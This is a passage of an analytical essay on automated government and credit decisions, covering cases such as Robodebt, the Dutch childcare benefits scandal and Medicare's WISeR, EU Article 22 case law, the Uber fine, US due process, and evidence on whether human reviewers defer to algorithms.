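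Even if the software does not maximise refusals, a company can raise its income without changing the model, by adjusting the threshold for sending requests to a clinician or the time a clinician may spend on each one. Medicare's rules require a licensed clinician to make any recommendation against payment, and doctors can resubmit a refused request. These are safeguards, but the same company employs or pays the reviewing clinicians.

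WISeR is therefore the clearest example here of a questionable objective, though the objective is in the contract. Medicare wants less wasteful care but pays for lower spending, which is easier to measure. The incentive alone does not prove the companies have wrongly refused care. Establishing that would require independent clinicians to review a sample of refusals.

### Which causes each case supports

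The table sets the cases against the five possible causes.

| Case | Objective | Rule | Data | No correction | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Assessment Tool | Not an optimiser | Doubtful ranking of needs, untested against results | Phone assessments may miss needs | A major cause | Pressure to ration a limited budget |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Contributed to discriminatory checks | The main cause of the large debts | Past records and nationality | Courts upheld the rule for years | Pressure to recover costs |
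| Smart Check | Contributed to unequal flags | No unlawful rule found | Past cases may not have matched new ones | Staff reviewed flags and the city stopped the pilot | No clear role |
| Robodebt | Not an optimiser | The main cause | Yearly figures used for fortnights | People had to disprove the debt | Large promised savings |
| South African grant | Not an optimiser | The main cause, on the High Court's ruling | Bank deposits treated as income | No new evidence on appeal | A limited budget |
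| WISeR | In the contractors' payment | No fault established | No fault established | Clinicians and resubmission | The main concern |

These cases give critics of single-objective systems only limited support. Three of the six systems applied fixed rules, and the worst harm in a fourth came from a rule about repaying benefits. Clerks with calculators could have applied the Robodebt formula or the Dutch recovery rule, although software let the Australian government pursue far more people. Switching between fixed rules and optimisers would not by itself have prevented these failures.

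A critic can reply that the institutions were pursuing a single number even where their software was not designed to. Robodebt was meant to save money, and the Dutch authority was under pressure to recover its costs. This is a reasonable complaint about how governments set targets, and it fits Nguyen's worry that a simple measure can displace the purpose it was meant to serve. But it applies equally to an office with no computers, and it weakens the case for banning one kind of software, since officials under the same pressure could do similar damage with another.

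These failures support the rights objection more than the pluralist one. Robodebt's victims and the Dutch parents had legal entitlements that officials ignored or misread, and their dispute with officials was not mainly about what makes a life go well. Adding a constraint to the software would not have helped, because officials would have written their own mistaken view of the law into it. Protecting such rights requires someone outside the agency who can say when it is wrong.

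Supporters of a single objective value consistency and openness, but they also have failures to explain. Robodebt applied one mistake consistently to hundreds of thousands of people, and the Australian health department did not publish details of its home-care algorithm until eleven months after it began using it. Supporters can fairly answer that these were failures to test and disclose, which their approach is meant to correct. Amsterdam, which did test its model, found the fault while the system was still small enough to abandon.

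Neither side can use these cases to estimate how often automated systems fail, because people investigate scandals far more often than systems that work. The shortage of scandals about true allocators is not reassuring either, because governments may use few of them, and a client who gets no hours because someone else gained more from them may never learn why.

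## Whether human review and a right to contest repair the harm

In the European Union, people denied credit or care by software can often demand an explanation and ask a human to reconsider. Many critics of automated decisions see this as the main remedy. How well it works depends on whether reviewers overrule the software in practice. It is also better for correcting a mistake about one person than for challenging the system's objective.

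### Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has a legal effect on them or affects them about as seriously. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this right as a ban, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

The ban does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must also contain safeguards, and the CJEU has held that these include the same rights. A European home-care agency would therefore probably need a statute before it could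 let software alone set Dee's hours, and would have to meet further conditions because it uses data about her health.

The obvious way around Article 22 is to have an official approve each result, so that the software no longer decides alone.

### When a score counts as the decision

The CJEU dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German company, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company how it had worked out her score. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but said the weights were a trade secret. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision.

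The CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused applicants with poor scores almost every time. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

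A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders used the score. Dee could make a similar argument if caseworkers approved 99% of the home-care software's results, but probably not if they changed 40% of them, even though the software might still have determined her own result.

### What an explanation has to contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had found she could not afford it. The firm that ran the check told her it had weighted certain data about her equally. The information it gave her suggested that her credit was good and did not explain the refusal.

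The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be clear enough for her to contest the result, so the firm cannot simply send her a complicated formula or describe every step of the calculation. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

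This kind of explanation is good at exposing factual mistakes. If the home-care agency told Dee that she would have received hours if her records had shown two recent hospital stays, and she had had two, she would know what to correct. It is much less useful against predictive multiplicity. A lender can truthfully tell Ben that he would have got the loan with £2,000 more income, without mentioning that an equally accurate model would have approved him on his current income.

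### The fine on Uber

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers and for not telling them enough about those decisions. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, summarises the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. The case covers events from 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The authority says Uber has since stopped the violations.

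The French regulator, in CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), explains that these decisions counted as automated because no human took part in them. Uber disputes this. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling of Reuters reports that Uber says its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions. The company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

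That figure leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it does not show how many drivers lost income. A right to dispute a suspension afterwards also helps a driver less if they live on daily fares, unless the company pays for the days lost to a wrongful suspension. But the authority fined Uber for how it made the decisions, which does not establish that most of the suspended drivers were innocent. Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 there was no final court ruling.

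### Proposed changes in the EU and a looser rule in Britain

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an effort to cut businesses' compliance costs. The draft would let a firm use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead, which would make it easier to automate routine refusals of credit, for example.

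By early November 2026 the EU had not adopted the change to Article 22, though it had adopted the part of the package on artificial intelligence in June. Member states agreed their negotiating position on the GDPR amendments on 21 October. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks with the European Parliament would start only once its members had agreed their own position. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, still described the amendments as proposals on 10 November.

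Britain has already relaxed its rules on automated decisions. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets an organisation automate a serious decision if it has a legitimate interest in doing so, which is not enough in the EU. The organisation must still tell people about automated decisions and let them contest the result and get a human review. The law firm therefore warns that Uber's process would not necessarily have been lawful in Britain.

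The British approach puts more of the burden on the individual. A ban requires the organisation to show that an exception applies before it automates a decision. The looser British rule lets the organisation automate first, so a person who does not know how to object, or is too ill to do so, is left with the automated decision. Australia's home-care law gives people less protection than either, because an assessor who sees that the result is wrong has no power to replace it.

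### Hearings in US law

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The main protection against government agencies is the constitutional guarantee of *due process*, which requires fair procedures before the state takes away someone's life, liberty or property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare payments count as property for this purpose. New York officials therefore had to offer people a hearing before stopping their payments. The court's main reason was that someone entitled to welfare might have nothing to live on while waiting for an appeal. At the hearing, people could speak in person and question the witnesses against them, and the official in charge had to be impartial and give reasons.

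Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court refused to extend this to disability benefits. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's payments on the basis of a questionnaire and medical reports. He could respond in writing beforehand, and could get a full hearing later with back payments if he won. The court decided that this was enough after considering three factors:

1. How much the person stands to lose.
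2. How likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce that risk.
3. The government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would cost.

On the first factor, the court noted that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on being poor. On the second, it thought written medical reports were fairly reliable. On the third, it expected hearings before every cut to be expensive, partly because the government would have to keep paying people who turned out not to qualify.

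Suppose an agency plans to stop 1,000 people's benefits, and 50 of them are entitled to keep them. Hearings would cost $400 each, or $400,000 in total, and would catch 40 of the 50 mistakes. Avoiding each wrongful cut would therefore cost $10,000. If better software reduces the mistakes to 10, and hearings would catch 8 of them, that cost rises to $50,000. The lower error rate weakens the case for hearings, although each of the 10 people has as much to lose as before.

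Due process, which critics of aggregation often recommend as a remedy, itself involves aggregation under the *Mathews* test. The court said explicitly that it judges a procedure by how well it works in most cases, not in rare exceptions. Someone with unusual circumstances may therefore get no hearing before their benefits are cut, because the software is accurate about everyone else. On Dworkin's account, a right should not give way so easily to ordinary savings.

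The test has limits that a simple cost-benefit calculation lacks. The court said that cost alone cannot settle the question, and that people must get some kind of hearing before they lose a benefit for good. So the weighing mostly determines the timing and form of the hearing, which can still matter a great deal. Back payments would not have undone the losses Justice Brennan described in his dissent: after Eldridge's payments stopped, his family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession.

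### An experiment in college admissions

A hearing or review helps only if the person in charge is willing to disagree with the software. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested part of this by examining whether a chance difference between two equally defensible models would affect whom a selective US university admitted.

The researchers trained two models to predict admission, identical except that one learned from a single year of past applications and the other from two. The models were about equally accurate, but when the researchers converted the predictions into scores from 1 to 10, the scores differed for 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see. Officers also read the whole application, and the university did not use the score as a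 cut-off.

If officers relied heavily on the score, applicants should have done better when the officers happened to see the higher of their two scores. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those shown with the higher score and 4.0% of those shown with the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance. It also did not grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened, although one would expect it to if officers were following the scores.

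This is good evidence that the officers did not simply pass the model's arbitrary choices on to applicants. But by the researchers' own estimate, the data rule out only effects larger than roughly one percentage point. When about 4% of applicants get in, a one-point effect would raise a person's chance by a quarter, which is enough to matter to applicants.

It is also unclear why the scores made so little difference. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that officers may have paid the scores little attention, or may have used them but disregarded small differences. Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, but that would happen even if nobody looked at the scores, because the models predict whom the university admits. If officers ignored the scores, human review protected applicants from an arbitrary model by making the model irrelevant, which an agency that bought software to improve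 its decisions would not want.

### When officials follow the software

Officials in other settings have been less independent. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded in 2022 that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because promising human oversight makes a faulty system seem acceptable. Lee and colleagues cite this argument to warn against treating their result as an endorsement of human review.

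In an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova (2024), people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations, the ones an overseer most needs to correct. In a 2025 study by Kyra Wilson and co-authors, 528 people chose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. They chose candidates of different races at equal rates without a biased recommendation, but when the AI favoured one race, they followed it up to 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters with a reputation to protect, so this figure may overstate how often experienced staff would defer.

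Research on child-welfare hotlines is more encouraging. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Hao-Fei Cheng and co-authors found that the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20% if staff had followed the algorithm alone, but was 9% when they used their own judgement. Maria De-Arteaga and co-authors also found that hotline staff were less likely to follow a score when it misstated the risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

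The hotline staff had information that the software lacked and the authority to act on it. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it has little basis for disagreeing. This suggests testing oversight before relying on it. An agency could, for example, insert some deliberately wrong results into a trial and count how many the reviewers catch. Green's broader proposal would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

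### Software that limits what officials can consider

Even a conscientious official may have to use software that leaves out some of the options the law allows. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) gives the example of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), which examiners at the US Social Security Administration must use when they first decide a disability claim. Its screens and compulsory fields take them through the five steps that the regulations require, and it then produces the official explanation of the decision.

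Although a human makes every one of these decisions, Talbert argues that if the program has no place for a legitimate line of reasoning, the examiner is unlikely to use it, and it will not appear in the explanation. A judge who later reviews the claim relies partly on that explanation, and so may not notice the omission and correct it on appeal.

In one update, the agency changed eCAT so that examiners could no longer inadvertently use a particular rule to decide a claim. Talbert sees this as changing how the law works in practice without amending the regulation. The change may also have been a sensible way to prevent mistakes, and the example does not show that anyone wrongly lost benefits. His stronger example is US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which used a tool that recommended whether to detain or release people, and then removed "release" from the possible recommendations. One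 study he cites estimated that this cut releases by half.

Article 22 would do little about either tool, because an official takes part in the decision. Talbert instead proposes that agencies disclose how such programs restrict officials' choices. If a change to the software significantly affects results, he thinks the agency should consider whether it must first consult the public, as US agencies usually must before they adopt a binding rule. That seems right for a change like removing "release", which affects thousands of people in the same way and which no individual appeal is likely to reverse.

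### What discretion costs

Giving officials more freedom also brings back the inconsistency that software was supposed to remove. Lee and colleagues describe earlier research by Albright on bail in Kentucky, where judges could override a recommendation based on a risk score. The judges chose harsher conditions than recommended more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Discretion therefore widened the racial gap in Kentucky, although it had narrowed the gap in Allegheny County.

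Reviewers can also reverse correct decisions. In a hypothetical case, software decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers reverse half of the wrong decisions they see, but also 5% of the right ones. The table compares reviewing every claim with reviewing only the appealed ones, assuming that 40 of the 100 people with wrong decisions and 45 of the other 900 appeal.

| | Claims reviewed | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes added | Mistakes left |
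|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No review** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| **Review of every claim** | 1,000 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| **Review of appeals only** | 85 | 20 | 2 | 82 |

Reviewing every decision achieves very little here, because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. Reviewers reduce the number of mistakes only if they are more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. If the software got only 2% of claims wrong, they would have to be more than 49 times as likely. An agency with accurate software therefore has good reason not to let staff change results whenever they disagree.

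Appeals do better in this example with less than a tenth of the work, because people often know when a decision about them is wrong. This is a good argument for a right to contest, even if reviewers are no wiser than the software. But 60 of the 100 people with wrong results never appeal, and they may well be the most ill or the least able to deal with officials. An agency can reach some of them by also reviewing cases in which equally good models disagree.

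Agencies can keep the override and limit inconsistency by requiring officials to give written reasons for changing a result, then checking whether different officials treat similar cases alike. If many officials override the software for the same reason, the rule is probably faulty, and the agency should correct it for everyone, including those who did not appeal.

### Which safeguard answers which complaint

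A right to contest is most useful when the software has a fact wrong or lacks one that matters. Other complaints need different safeguards.

| Complaint | Safeguard | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The software used a wrong fact or missed a relevant one | An explanation, and a review that accepts new evidence | Some people will not ask for it |
| The agency misread the person's legal rights | A court or tribunal outside the agency | It may take years, or accept the agency's mistake |
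| An equally accurate model would have decided differently | Comparing models, then reviewing cases on which they disagree | An ordinary explanation does not reveal the disagreement |
| The person loses income before anyone reviews the case | A hearing first, or payment until the appeal is over | The agency may pay people who turn out not to qualify |
| The objective leaves out something important | Public debate about the objective, with power to change it | Some people will still reject the result |

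Individual review is a poor answer to the last complaint. Clients who disagree with the objective need a say in choosing it. If Dee appeals because the agency counts hospital admissions and ignores pain, a sympathetic reviewer might give her more hours. But the reviewer would be applying a personal ranking of values, and another reviewer might give a client with the same needs no extra hours.

Appeals are also harder to run fairly when an agency divides a fixed supply of care hours. If Dee proves that she is entitled to 20 hours, those hours will probably come from Cai, who was not at her hearing. The agency could let him contest his own cut, but if he won, it would have to take the hours from someone else. A reserve of unallocated hours would let the agency correct mistakes without reopening other people's cases, though it would have fewer hours to give out at the start.
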